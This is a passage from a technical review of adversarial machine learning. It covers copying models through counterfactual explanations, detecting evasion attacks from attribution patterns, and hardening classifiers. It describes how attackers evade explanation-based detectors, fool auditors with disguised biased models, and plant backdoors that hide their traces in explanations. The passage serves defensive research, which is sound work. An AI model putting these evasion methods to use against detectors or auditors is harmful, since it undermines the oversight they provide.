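Coarser output can also hurt honest users more than attackers. If the toy service rounds its counterfactuals to one decimal place, the counterfactual for the program at (6, 0.5, 0) becomes (6.0, 0.4, −0.1). This hides the role of x1, and it's also wrong because the rounded point scores 0.1 and is still malicious. An attacker can avoid the problem by asking about an input far from the boundary. The point (7, 10, 12) scores 100, and its rounded counterfactual is (4.6, 0.5, 0.1). The features fall by 2.4, 9.5 and 11.9, close to the ratio 1 : 4 : 5.

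A service might instead return counterfactuals that are well past the boundary. Wang and colleagues required the model to be between 60% and 90% confident in the new class, and the setting made only a slight difference to their copies. Neural networks tend to become confident very close to the boundary, so even a counterfactual with 90% confidence reveals roughly where the boundary is. Otto and colleagues studied counterfactuals with a guaranteed safety margin for linear models. In their analysis, the margin doubles the number of queries needed to copy the model, but each additional query requires only a label, which most services return anyway. The margin does help applicants, because the advice still works if their details turn out slightly different.

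A distance measure that favours changes to few features, such as L1, seems a better trade-off. In Otto and colleagues' analysis, copying a linear model with 100 features takes 101 counterfactuals under L1, compared with 1 under L2. On real data, Wang and colleagues also got worse copies from L1 counterfactuals than from L2 ones when queries were scarce. Many users would lose nothing, since advice that changes few features is also easier to follow.

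Other restrictions make explanations less useful to users. Aïvodji and colleagues' copies improved when the service returned several counterfactuals per query, so returning only one should slow an attacker, but it gives applicants less choice about how to improve their chances. Wang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, explaining only unfavourable decisions. This would block DualCF's second request, but successful applicants could no longer ask what might cause the lender to reject them later.

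Query limits protect complicated models better than simple ones. An attacker may be able to copy a linear model after one counterfactual, but may need thousands to copy a large decision tree. For the neural network trained on the Adult data, an attacker who knows the data's distribution needs about 250 queries to reach 92% agreement with it, which would take five accounts if each were limited to 50 explanations. Aïvodji and colleagues note that the queries in their attack don't depend on earlier answers, so the attacker can divide them among accounts in advance and make each account look like an ordinary customer's. The same limit would be a greater obstacle to an outside auditor who wants to check thousands of decisions openly under one name.

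## Detecting attacks by their attribution patterns

Limiting what a service releases can slow an attacker down, but some altered inputs will still arrive, and the service can try to detect them. Several detectors assume that an altered input's attributions should look unusual, because the classifier may have reached a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way.

Suppose an attacker takes the toy program at (6, 0.5, 0) and lowers x3 from 0 to −1.6. The score falls from 1 to −7, exactly the score of the average program, so it doesn't look suspicious. But the SHAP values of a typical benign program are all close to 0, while this program's are now 6, 2 and −8, because x3 is cancelling strong evidence from the other two features.

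Attributions add less if the attacker stops at the boundary. The fast gradient sign method moved the program to (5.9, 0.4, −0.1), where the SHAP values are 5.9, 1.6 and −0.5. This profile is also unusual for a benign program, but the score is 0, so a rule that flags every score near the threshold would catch the program without any explanation. Measuring the gain from explanations therefore requires a comparison with a detector that uses only the scores or the inputs.

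### From attributions to an alarm

Most of these detectors are built and used like this:

1. Collect normal inputs and run known attacks on many of them.
2. Compute attributions for the normal and the attacked inputs.
3. Train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart from the attributions alone. It gives each input a suspicion score.
4. Choose an alarm threshold, usually by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable.
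5. In operation, explain each new prediction and raise the alarm if the suspicion score is above the threshold.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

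False alarms matter a lot because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a detector catches 96% of attacks and wrongly flags 4% of normal inputs. In a test set that is half attacks, 96% of its alarms are correct. If only one input in 1,000 is an attack, the detector raises about 40 false alarms for every attack it catches.

### Detectors for images and text

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) describes a detector of this kind for networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The detector uses SHAP values for the neurons in the network's next-to-last layer instead of for pixels, because those neurons represent higher-level features. Each image gets a "signature", a table with one SHAP value for every combination of neuron and class.

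In one example, an attack made the network label a car as a cat. Ordinary cars had five distinctive rows in their signatures. The altered car kept two of them and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues speculate that small attacks change only a class's fragile features and leave its robust ones in place, which would explain the mixture.

The detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 on attacks including the fast gradient sign method, its multi-step versions and the Carlini-Wagner attack. It also did well on attack methods that were not in its training data. However, the attacks in the dataset targeted the image classifier, not the detector.

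It is also unclear how much SHAP contributed. In most image classifiers, the next-to-last layer feeds into the class scores through a single set of weights. If SHAP explains those scores, a neuron's SHAP value for a class is just its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average, as with the features of the toy detector. A detector trained on the plain activations would then have the same information and be the natural control. Fidel and colleagues list an earlier detector that used activations and averaged 87% accuracy, but it was tested on other attacks and scored with a different measure.

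Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, use a simpler warning sign. Their method blanks out one pixel at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i blanked out),

where f is the probability of the predicted class. Altered images tended to have more widely spread attributions than natural ones. The basic version of the method therefore needs no second classifier. It raises the alarm when the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the attributions is too large.

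Part of this spread may come from the use of probabilities. If the toy detector converted its score to a probability with the logistic function, a one-point drop from a score of 0 would lower the probability of malware by 0.23. The same drop from a score of 10 would lower it by less than 0.0001. Attributions will therefore tend to spread out near the boundary even for inputs that nobody has tampered with, and these may set off false alarms.

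This would also explain why Yang and colleagues found that their basic method did poorly when an attack pushed an image well past the boundary, making the network confident in the wrong class. They then also measured the spread for neurons in the middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remain, and combined the measurements using logistic regression. They report that this full method matched or beat three established detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including on attacks of mixed confidence.

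Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) later applied this kind of detection to text. In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, they trained detectors on the SHAP values of the words in news articles and reviews. The attack, PWWS, replaces influential words with synonyms until the label changes, so a spell checker won't detect it. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

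| Texts | Best SHAP-based detector | Earlier detector based on word frequency | Texts used, half of them attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (AG News) | 0.91 | not reported | 100,000 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.96 | 0.77 | 3,580 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.77 | 0.63 | 3,162 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.94 | not reported | 940 |

These are large improvements over the earlier detector. But Huber and colleagues trained and tested on the same attack, against one type of network, and a fifth of the Yelp data is only 188 texts. PWWS also picks words partly by how much the output changes when they are removed, which is close to what SHAP measures, so it may be an unusually easy attack for SHAP to expose. A detector limited to a straight-line boundary between normal and attacked explanations scored 0.67 on the news articles, compared with about 0.9 for the more flexible ones. Normal and attacked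 explanations therefore differ in a more complicated way than altered texts having larger SHAP values.

Recent results on images are in a similar range to those from 2019. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a general method for spotting unusual model behaviour, developed mainly for backdoors, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The method's AUC was 0.98 for a multi-step gradient attack and 0.97 for AutoAttack, a much stronger standard test. It was lower for the one-step fast gradient sign method (0.88) and for Square (0.89), which doesn't use gradients.

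### Fragile predictions, fragile explanations and disguised models

Detecting attacks by their attribution patterns assumes that an attacker changes the prediction without trying to control the explanation. Research on attacks against explanations casts doubt on this assumption, although it covers several different problems.

Adversarial examples exploit fragile predictions, but explanations can also be fragile, meaning that a tiny change to the input alters the attributions but not the predicted class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou demonstrated this for neural networks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) summarises. *eXIAA* (2025) attacks the explanations of newer image classifiers, including a vision transformer, and covers explanations produced by Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP.

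Fragile explanations mainly cause false alarms in a detector. If harmless changes to an input can greatly change its attributions, unusual attributions are weaker evidence of an evasion attack. Someone could also trigger false alarms on purpose until staff stopped taking them seriously.

Slack and colleagues (2020) studied a different threat, in which the owner of a biased model wants to hide the bias from an auditor. Many of the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME rely on don't resemble real data, so the researchers could build models that gave biased answers on real cases and unbiased ones on those inputs. The explanations then highlighted irrelevant features instead of race or gender.

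Chauhan and colleagues reproduced this result on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. The deception's success depended on how well the model could recognise artificial inputs. LIME resisted the deception until recognition reached an F1 score of about 0.75, then failed quickly. SHAP started to fail at around 0.5, but more gradually.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes backdoors that control a model's explanations as well as its predictions. Explanations look normal on ordinary inputs, and when the attacker's pattern is present, the backdoor can hide the traces that the pattern would otherwise leave in the attributions. A company that trained its own malware detector has no reason to plant such a backdoor, but one that bought or downloaded its detector should worry. Another attack uses poisoned training data to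 plant the wrong prediction and small changes to each input to adjust the explanation.

### Changing the answer while keeping the explanation

The most direct threat to an attribution-based detector is an input that is misclassified but has a normal-looking explanation. Zhang and colleagues studied such attacks on image classifiers in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020). *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), a review of attacks on explanations, cites that paper as an example of keeping an explanation unchanged to hide tampering with the input.

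In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on measurements taken over time, such as heart recordings. Their attack is designed to produce a chosen wrong label while the explanation still points to the evidence for the original class. They compared it with an ordinary multi-step gradient attack with the same limit on how much each value could change.

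The table gives results for TimeX++, an explanation method for time series. "Match" measures how well the explanation picks out the part of the series that determines the correct class, with 1 being perfect. The noise column shows the match after random changes of the same size. These changes rarely produced the chosen label.

| Data | Success, ordinary attack | Success, explanation-keeping attack | Match, ordinary attack | Match, random noise | Match, explanation-keeping attack |
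|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | 0.846 | 0.848 | 0.258 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| SeqComb-UV (synthetic) | 0.502 | 0.568 | 0.465 | 0.471 | 0.577 |
| SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | 0.745 | 0.789 | 0.484 | 0.452 | 0.661 |
| Heart recordings | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.639 | 0.636 | 0.713 |

On LowVar, the ordinary attack badly distorted the explanation, as the premise implies. The attack designed to preserve the explanation succeeded just as often, and its explanations matched the true evidence even better than those of inputs with random noise. Someone who trusted a prediction because its explanation looked right would have missed this second attack.

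The other three datasets are a problem for the premise even without a clever attacker, because the match was about the same after the ordinary attack as after random noise. The same is true for the two other explanation methods in the study, one of which is Integrated Gradients, apart from a slightly larger gap on SeqComb-UV. These results are averages over many inputs, so a trained detector might still find subtler differences. But an alarm based on this match would have had very little basis for telling the attack from noise.

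Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why ordinary attacks can disturb explanations. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, one step of the fast gradient sign method adds attribution outside the relevant region of a time series, and that the total added grows with the number of values there. Each value gains only a little, but the total can be large in a long series. This resembles the spread of attribution that *ML-LOO* detects in images. An attacker can avoid much of it by changing only some stretches of the series.

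In this study, the attacker had white-box access to the classifier and the explanation method and needed gradients from both, so the attack doesn't directly apply to sampling-based SHAP estimates or LIME. Wang and colleagues also didn't test it against a trained detector. A detector like that of Fidel and colleagues might even flag the result, because an input labelled "abnormal" would come with an explanation typical of "normal". To fool it, the attacker would probably have to imitate the explanations of the new class instead of preserving the original explanation.

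### A guarantee that altered features will show up

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for one kind of classifier. If an attacker changes the classifier's answer by altering a limited number of features, the explanation's highest-ranked features must include at least a certain number of the altered ones.

The classifier has to decide by a vote over random parts of the input. With d features, it repeatedly keeps a random set of k features, masks the rest, and asks an ordinary model for a label. The most common label wins. The importance of feature i for a label is

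αᵢ = (1/d) × the probability that the model votes for that label when feature i is among the k features kept.

These importances add up to the label's share of the vote. They also rank the features in the same order as Shapley values computed for the voting classifier.

The guarantee is easiest to see with k = 1. Suppose an email has ten words and each casts one vote, eight for "spam" and two for "not spam". An attacker who may change four words must flip four spam votes to change the result, because flipping three would only produce a tie. Six words now vote "not spam", and each has an importance of 1/10 for that label, while the other four have 0. A report of the six most important words must include all four altered ones, because the attack only works if they all vote "not spam".

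With larger sets, the altered features share credit with whatever unaltered features happen to be in the same sets, so the guarantee gets weaker. Wang and Jia bound this effect. To overturn the result, the altered features' total importance for the new label must rise by at least

(p_old − p_new) / 2k,

where p_old and p_new are the two labels' shares of the vote before the attack. The rise in any unaltered feature's importance is limited by how often it appears alongside an altered one. Comparing the two limits gives the smallest number of altered features that the report can contain. The guarantee is stronger when the original vote was lopsided, the sets are small, the report lists more features and the attacker can change fewer.

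For images, Wang and Jia treated square patches as features, masked 95% of them in each vote, and reported the top 5%. The table shows the average share of altered patches guaranteed to be among those reported.

| Images | Accuracy without an attack | At most 1 altered patch | At most 3 | At most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
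| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

This holds against any attack within the limit, including one that defeats ordinary attributions by keeping the explanation looking normal. But the report lists its top features whether or not anyone has altered the input, so the defender has to detect the attack some other way. An analyst who already suspects an attack can use the report to decide where to look.

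The defender also has to calculate the guarantee from the unaltered input. This is possible with test data, but there is usually no clean version of a suspicious email that has just arrived. The guarantee assumes an upper limit on the number of altered features, so it does not cover an attack like the fast gradient sign method, which changes nearly all of them. Because the votes are a random sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, which was 99% in the text experiments.

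Voting takes most of the computation. Wang and Jia ran the model 1,000 times per text and 10,000 times per image to make predictions, while an ordinary classifier needs one run. After that, computing the attributions takes about 0.03 seconds and the guarantee less than half a second. Accuracy can also fall because the model sees only a small part of each input. The method reached 72% on CIFAR-10, where standard networks exceed 90%.

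Voting didn't make the text classifiers hard to fool either. An attack that swaps words for synonyms changed the answer for 92% of texts from SST-2, 56% from IMDb and 88% from AG News. The ten top-ranked words included 84%, 29% and 53% of the altered words. Ordinary Shapley values for the underlying model did about as well, with 86%, 24% and 52%. The IMDb figures are low partly because the attack changed about 14 words per review. The advantage over Shapley values was larger for backdoors in IMDb reviews, where the top five words included 89% of the trigger words, compared with 49% for Shapley values.

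### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Noppel and Wressnegger expect that attackers who know how to manipulate explanations could easily evade detectors that depend on them. They give the example of adaptive attacks that can bypass Februus, a defence that uses explanations to locate backdoor patterns in images.

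The review sorts attacks by what the attacker can change (the input, the model or the whole system) and by what happens to the prediction and the explanation. Applied to detectors, these distinctions imply that an adaptive test should include the following:

- **Knowledge.** The attacker knows the classifier, the explanation method and its baseline, the detector and the alarm threshold.
- **A joint goal.** An attack succeeds only if the label is wrong and no alarm sounds. If an ordinary attack fools the classifier 85% of the time and the detector catches 90% of those cases, the joint success rate is 8.5%. The test should measure how far an adaptive attacker can raise that figure.
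- **Several target explanations.** The attacker should try to keep the original explanation and also to copy one from a real member of the new class. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that a copied explanation is sure to be plausible.
- **Realistic limits.** The adaptive attack should obey the same restrictions as the ordinary one on the size of the change and on which features can change.
- **Tampering before deployment.** If the model or its training data came from outside, the test should include backdoors that control explanations.

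The same test should compare the detector with one that doesn't use explanations. Attributions might add little against ordinary attacks but still force an adaptive attacker to make larger changes, or they might be easier for the attacker to manipulate than the scores.

Making explanations more stable doesn't necessarily help detect attacks. Many defences against fragile explanations try to ensure that a small change to an input causes only a small change in its attributions. But this stability helps an attacker who wants to change the label while keeping the explanation the same. A defender could instead require the explanation to change noticeably whenever the label does. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that this would help an attacker who wants to change both the label and the explanation, and they leave open how far the two requirements conflict.

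Combining several explanation methods looks more promising, because an attack on one method often fails on methods of a different type. Chauhan and colleagues tried this by multiplying each feature's SHAP value by its LIME value. On COMPAS, the combination revealed the hidden bias more reliably than either method alone. But each disguised model in that test was built to fool either SHAP or LIME, and the researchers acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a model built to fool the combination.

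## Using attributions to harden a classifier

A detector raises an alarm but leaves the classifier's weak points in place. A defender can also retrain the classifier to remove them, using attributions or slopes to decide what should change. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise the loss J. Hardening methods add a penalty or a limit, which depends on the aim:

| Aim | What training minimises |
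|---|---|
| Stop relying on a bad feature | J + λ · the average of (∂s/∂xⱼ)² over the bad features |
| Flatten the score around each input | J + λ · the sum of (∂J/∂xⱼ)² over all features |
| Spread reliance over more features | J, with every weight wⱼ held between a lower and an upper limit |

Here s is the score, the fractions are slopes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Squaring the slopes penalizes steep ones whether they are positive or negative.

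The standard defence, adversarial training, needs no attributions. It minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each training input:

the sum over training inputs of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum covers every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In practice, an attack, often PGD (a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method), finds δ. Several attribution-based defences include adversarial training, so they have to outperform adversarial training alone to show that the attributions help.

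Removing a classifier's reliance on one bad feature can also increase its reliance on another. Suppose the toy detector's owner decides that x3 is a shortcut, and the penalty drives its weight from 5 to 0. The program at (6, 0.5, 0) still scores 1, and the smallest single-feature change that gets it past the detector rises from 0.2 in x3 to 0.25 in x2. But if x2 and x3 usually occur together in malware, retraining may shift the lost weight onto x2. With a weight of 6 on x2 and a constant of −8, the program still scores 1, but lowering x2 by 0.17 is enough to get it past the detector, which is a smaller change than the 0.2 needed before the repair.

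### Penalising slopes

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested slope penalties as a defence against adversarial examples. Their networks minimise

H(y, ŷ) + λ‖∇ₓH(y, ŷ)‖².

H is the cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the predicted probabilities ŷ move away from the correct label y. The second term squares the slope of this loss with respect to each feature and adds up the results. The idea dates to 1992. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) covers both this use and a second one, in which the penalty applies only to chosen features and makes a network predict for reasons its designer approves of.

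On three sets of small images, the penalised networks resisted adversarial examples that Ross and Doshi-Velez had built to fool other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to the attack strength it had trained on (ε = 0.3), and the penalty generally did better beyond that. Combining the two methods gave the most robust networks on photos of house numbers. However, the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks built against them.

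One possible reason is that a small slope in the loss doesn't imply a distant boundary. If the toy detector turns its score into a probability p with the logistic function, the penalty for a malicious program is (1 − p)² · 42, which is about 3 for the program at (6, 0.5, 0). Now multiply all the weights and the constant by 10. The score becomes 10, p becomes 0.99995, and the penalty drops below 0.00001, but the boundary hasn't moved at all. (Training on many inputs limits this trick, because the penalty grows for inputs on the wrong side.)

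Ross and Doshi-Velez saw an extreme case in defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened predictions. On two of the three datasets, the gradients vanished and the one-step attack left the images unchanged, so the network looked robust. But adversarial examples made for other networks fooled it at least as easily as they fooled an undefended one. Tests of a hardened classifier should therefore include both white-box attacks and attacks that don't use its gradients.

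More recent results for the slope penalty are poor. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran PGD against networks trained with the penalty on eight photo datasets. Under attack, these networks were more accurate than ordinary ones on five datasets and less accurate on three. Their accuracy was below 16% on six of the eight.

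### Suppressing the features that LIME flags

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, apply the slope penalty selectively. They train an image classifier, use LIME to find spurious features, retrain, and repeat. Recomputing the explanations in each round is sensible, because it gives the method a chance to notice when reliance has moved elsewhere. A feature counts as spurious if it meets at least one of three conditions:

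- Its LIME attribution is large, but a well-trained reference network doesn't treat it as important.
- The score's slope in that feature is steep, again without support from the reference network.
- Its LIME attribution varies a lot when the input changes slightly.

The method masks the spurious features in the training images and minimises

L_task + α · L_adv + λ · L_reg.

L_task is the cross-entropy on ordinary images. L_adv is the same loss on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, so minimizing it is a form of adversarial training. L_reg is the average squared slope over the spurious features, and α and λ are weights.

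The reference network matters a great deal here, but the formula that combines the three conditions omits it and uses only thresholds. With thresholds of 3 for attributions and slopes, the formula would flag every feature of the toy detector: x1 because its LIME attribution is 6, and x2 and x3 because their slopes are 4 and 5. If the reference network has learned the same shortcut as the classifier, comparing the two won't reveal it.

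Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a common image network, on two sets of small photographs. The table shows its accuracy under attack.

| Images | Attack | ε | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One step | 0.01 | 54.3% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | One step | 0.03 | 22.0% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.01 | 44.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | One step | 0.01 | 30.4% | 43.6% |
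| CIFAR-100 | One step | 0.03 | 11.4% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.01 | 23.1% | 42.0% |

These gains are large, and Wang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on ordinary images as minimal. But they compare the refined network only with the original one. Adversarial training alone normally brings large gains against these attacks, so the table doesn't show whether LIME contributed anything. The researchers also don't report an attack designed to defeat the defence.

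The results on corrupted photographs are harder to interpret. With added Gaussian noise and a one-step attack at ε = 0.01, the refined network was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% on clean photographs under the same attack. The original network also did better on the noisy photographs. Noise should make the task harder, so the two sets of figures probably come from different set-ups. On foggy photographs, refinement raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03 only from 0% to 2%.

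Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the change needed to fool the refined network. They assume that the slopes of spurious features are small, then treat them as zero. But small slopes can add up across many pixels, as the fast gradient sign method shows, so the bound is better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

### Deleting positions from radio signals

A defence for radio receivers removes suspect inputs altogether. The classifier identifies a signal's modulation, the scheme that encodes information in the radio wave, from 128 points in time. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, proceed as follows:

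1. A separate network decides whether a signal has been attacked. Clean signals go to the original classifier.
2. The defender computes SHAP values for 330 attacked signals whose true modulation is known, and adds them up for each point in time.
3. The defender deletes the points with the most negative totals, which on average count most against the correct answer.
4. The classifier trains a little further on 2,000 attacked signals with those points deleted, and then handles the attacked traffic.

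The further training minimises the usual cross-entropy, so SHAP changes the inputs, not the objective. At the highest attack strength, the defence raised accuracy over the undefended classifier by about 25 points against the one-step attack and 34 points against PGD. Adversarial training performed comparably against weak PGD attacks but worse against strong ones.

Dong and colleagues also ran their method without the SHAP step, a control that the LIME study lacked. The full method did clearly better, and its advantage grew as the attack got stronger. This is the best evidence in this group that attributions improved a defence, though deleting the same number of randomly chosen points would have been a better control.

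The defence also makes the generous assumption that the defender has labelled signals hit by the same attack as the live traffic. In the tests, the attacks came before the deletions. Dong and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker, who would compute the changes against the retrained classifier and put them all in the remaining points.

### Adversarial training with heatmaps

Chen and colleagues combine adversarial training with control over where a network finds its evidence. Their method uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap by weighting a layer's internal activations by their average slopes. The objective is

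L_cls + 0.5 · L_adv + L_egl + L_reg.

L_cls is the usual classification loss. Writing Φ(x) for the heatmap and x′ for a version of x altered by PGD, the other terms are:

- L_adv = KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) + 0.2 · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖₂. The first part measures how far the attack moves the predicted probabilities, and the second how far it moves the heatmap.
- L_egl = BCE(Φ(x), M(x)). This measures the mismatch between the heatmap and a guide map M(x) that marks where the evidence ought to be.
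- L_reg blends pairs of images from the same class. It penalises wrong answers on the blends, heatmaps that don't match a blend of the two original heatmaps, and heatmaps that are large overall.

The guide map is a greyscale copy of the image, so it needs no human labelling. But it is crude, because brightness isn't the same as relevance. For a dark animal on snow, for example, the map highlights the snow rather than the animal.

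The experiments used a ResNet-50 on four collections of everyday photographs and on wildlife photographs from four camera locations. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and under ten steps of PGD with ε = 0.02. The last column gives the results for the same method without L_egl.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: clean / attacked | Full method: clean / attacked | No guide map: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
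| Caltech101 | 98.7% / 38.5% | 99.7% / 98.2% | 97.3% |
| LabelMe | 76.2% / 4.2% | 78.7% / 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 81.3% / 7.0% | 83.6% / 52.2% | 55.2% |
| VOC2007 | 84.9% / 13.0% | 86.7% / 45.2% | 47.6% |
| Location 38 | 86.0% / 9.8% | 85.2% / 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Location 43 | 80.4% / 16.4% | 81.7% / 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Location 46 | 79.1% / 3.6% | 78.7% / 42.4% | 42.8% |
| Location 100 | 92.3% / 12.1% | 91.2% / 55.3% | 62.4% |

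The full method greatly improved accuracy under attack with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The improvement didn't come from the guide map, though. Without the map, the network did as well or better under attack on six of the eight datasets, and its average accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 56.5% for the full method. When Chen and colleagues instead removed L_adv and kept the guide map, accuracy under attack fell to 19% or less on LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007, Location 43 and Location 46.

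This is still not a comparison with plain adversarial training, because the version without the guide map keeps the blending and the penalty on changes in the heatmap, either of which could have helped. The main comparison doesn't include plain adversarial training with PGD either, only other specialised methods.

Chen and colleagues argue that the guide map is worth using because it improves explanations. They measure explanation quality partly by deleting the highlighted region and recording how far the probability of the correct class drops. Adding the guide map increased the drop on four datasets and reduced it on the other four, so even this benefit is inconsistent. Better guides might help more. When they replaced the greyscale maps with human-labelled ones, accuracy on photographs from unfamiliar collections rose, in one case from 46.6% to 56.8%, but that test didn't involve an attack.

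The accuracy gains under attack were smaller against several stronger white-box attacks, but they did not disappear. On the wildlife photographs, the full method had around 10% to 20% accuracy under high-strength PGD, while most of the other methods were near 0%. The study doesn't include an attack that uses only the classifier's scores or labels. Such a test would help rule out gradient masking as part of the explanation for the gains.

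### Spreading the weights

The toy detector's weights of 1, 4 and 5 leave it exposed to anyone who can change x3. Suppose its owner replaces each of them with 10/3, which keeps the total at 10, and resets the constant to −62/3 so that the program at (6, 0.5, 0) still scores 1. The distances to the boundary are then:

| What the attacker can do | Weights 1, 4, 5 | Weights 10/3 each |
|---|---|---|
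| Change one feature | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Take the shortest straight line | 0.154 | 0.173 |
| Change every feature by the same amount | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An attacker limited to one feature must now change it 1.5 times as much as before. The difficulty is the same for an attacker who can change all three, because the total weight is still 10 and moving every feature by ε shifts the score by 10ε.

However, the new detector misses some programs that the original caught. A program at (0, 2, 0) scored 1 on the original but scores −14 on the new one, so it gets through without any disguise. In practice, training has to find weights that are fairly even and still separate the classes.

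Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, did this for Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware. Its features record whether an app contains particular items, such as a permission or a call to a system function. Their version, Sec-SVM, minimises

½ · Σ wⱼ² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ · s(xᵢ)), with every wⱼ between a lower and an upper limit.

The first sum keeps the weights small. In the second, yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for a benign app. Each term is 0 when the app is on the correct side of the boundary and its score has an absolute value of at least 1. Otherwise, the term grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. C sets the balance between the two sums. Without the limits, this is the ordinary support vector machine (SVM) that Drebin uses.

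At a 1% false alarm rate, the attacker had to change two features per app to reduce the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%, and 15 to do the same to Sec-SVM. The researchers call this about a tenfold improvement, though 15 divided by 2 is 7.5. The detectors differ because of their weights. In the worst case, one change could lower the ordinary detector's score by about 2.5 on average, but Sec-SVM's by only 0.5.

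This gain did hold against an adaptive attacker who knew Sec-SVM's weights and changed the most influential features first, which is the best possible strategy against a linear detector with yes-or-no features. Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware when nobody attacked it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* reports a similar loss in a later reimplementation and attributes it partly to the defence and partly to minor problems in training.

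The attacker's best targets also changed. Against the ordinary detector, the most frequent changes added items that malware rarely contains. Against Sec-SVM, the attack mostly removed items that malware often contains, such as a call that looks up the phone's network operator, found in 46% of the malware. This shift probably favours the defender, because removing code from a working app is harder than adding unused code. Demontis, Melis and colleagues also tried using only features from the app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, because attackers can't easily remove those features. That version detected much less malware.

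An attacker who makes enough changes to the malware can defeat any of these detectors. When the altered malware has almost the same recorded features as benign apps, no choice of weights can separate them, so the defender needs features that are harder to fake.

### Which attackers even weights stop

The best restriction on the weights depends on the attacker's own limits. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, draw on earlier theory to match the two for linear SVMs:

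| What limits the attacker | What to penalise | Typical weights |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of all the changes (L1) | The largest weight | Even |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | The sum of squared weights | Mostly small, few exactly 0 |
| The largest change to any feature (L∞) | The sum of absolute weights | Many exactly 0 |

In the case in the last row, the classifier should concentrate its weight on fewer features instead of spreading it. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for linear models when an attacker can change every feature a little. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018), Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues instead use sparsity to simplify the input before it reaches the classifier.

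The toy detector shows why using fewer features can help. With the score x1 − 5, the program at (6, 0.5, 0) still scores 1, and even an attacker who can change all three features has to lower x1 by a full unit. But this detector misses any malware with an ordinary x1.

Image attacks usually change every pixel, so we shouldn't expect to stop them by making a network rely on more of the image. Chen and colleagues included SGDrop in their comparison, a method that hides the most important regions during training so that the network learns to use others. Under PGD attack, networks trained with SGDrop were less accurate than ordinarily trained ones on four of the eight datasets.

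The weights also need to be even across the features an attacker can exploit. In a test on malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, Demontis, Russu and colleagues found that one detector was more secure than an ordinary SVM despite having less even weights. Their measure of evenness included all the weights, even those this attacker couldn't exploit.

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tried to predict robustness from how evenly an explanation spreads its attributions. One of their measures is

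(1/m) · Σ|rⱼ| / max|rⱼ|,

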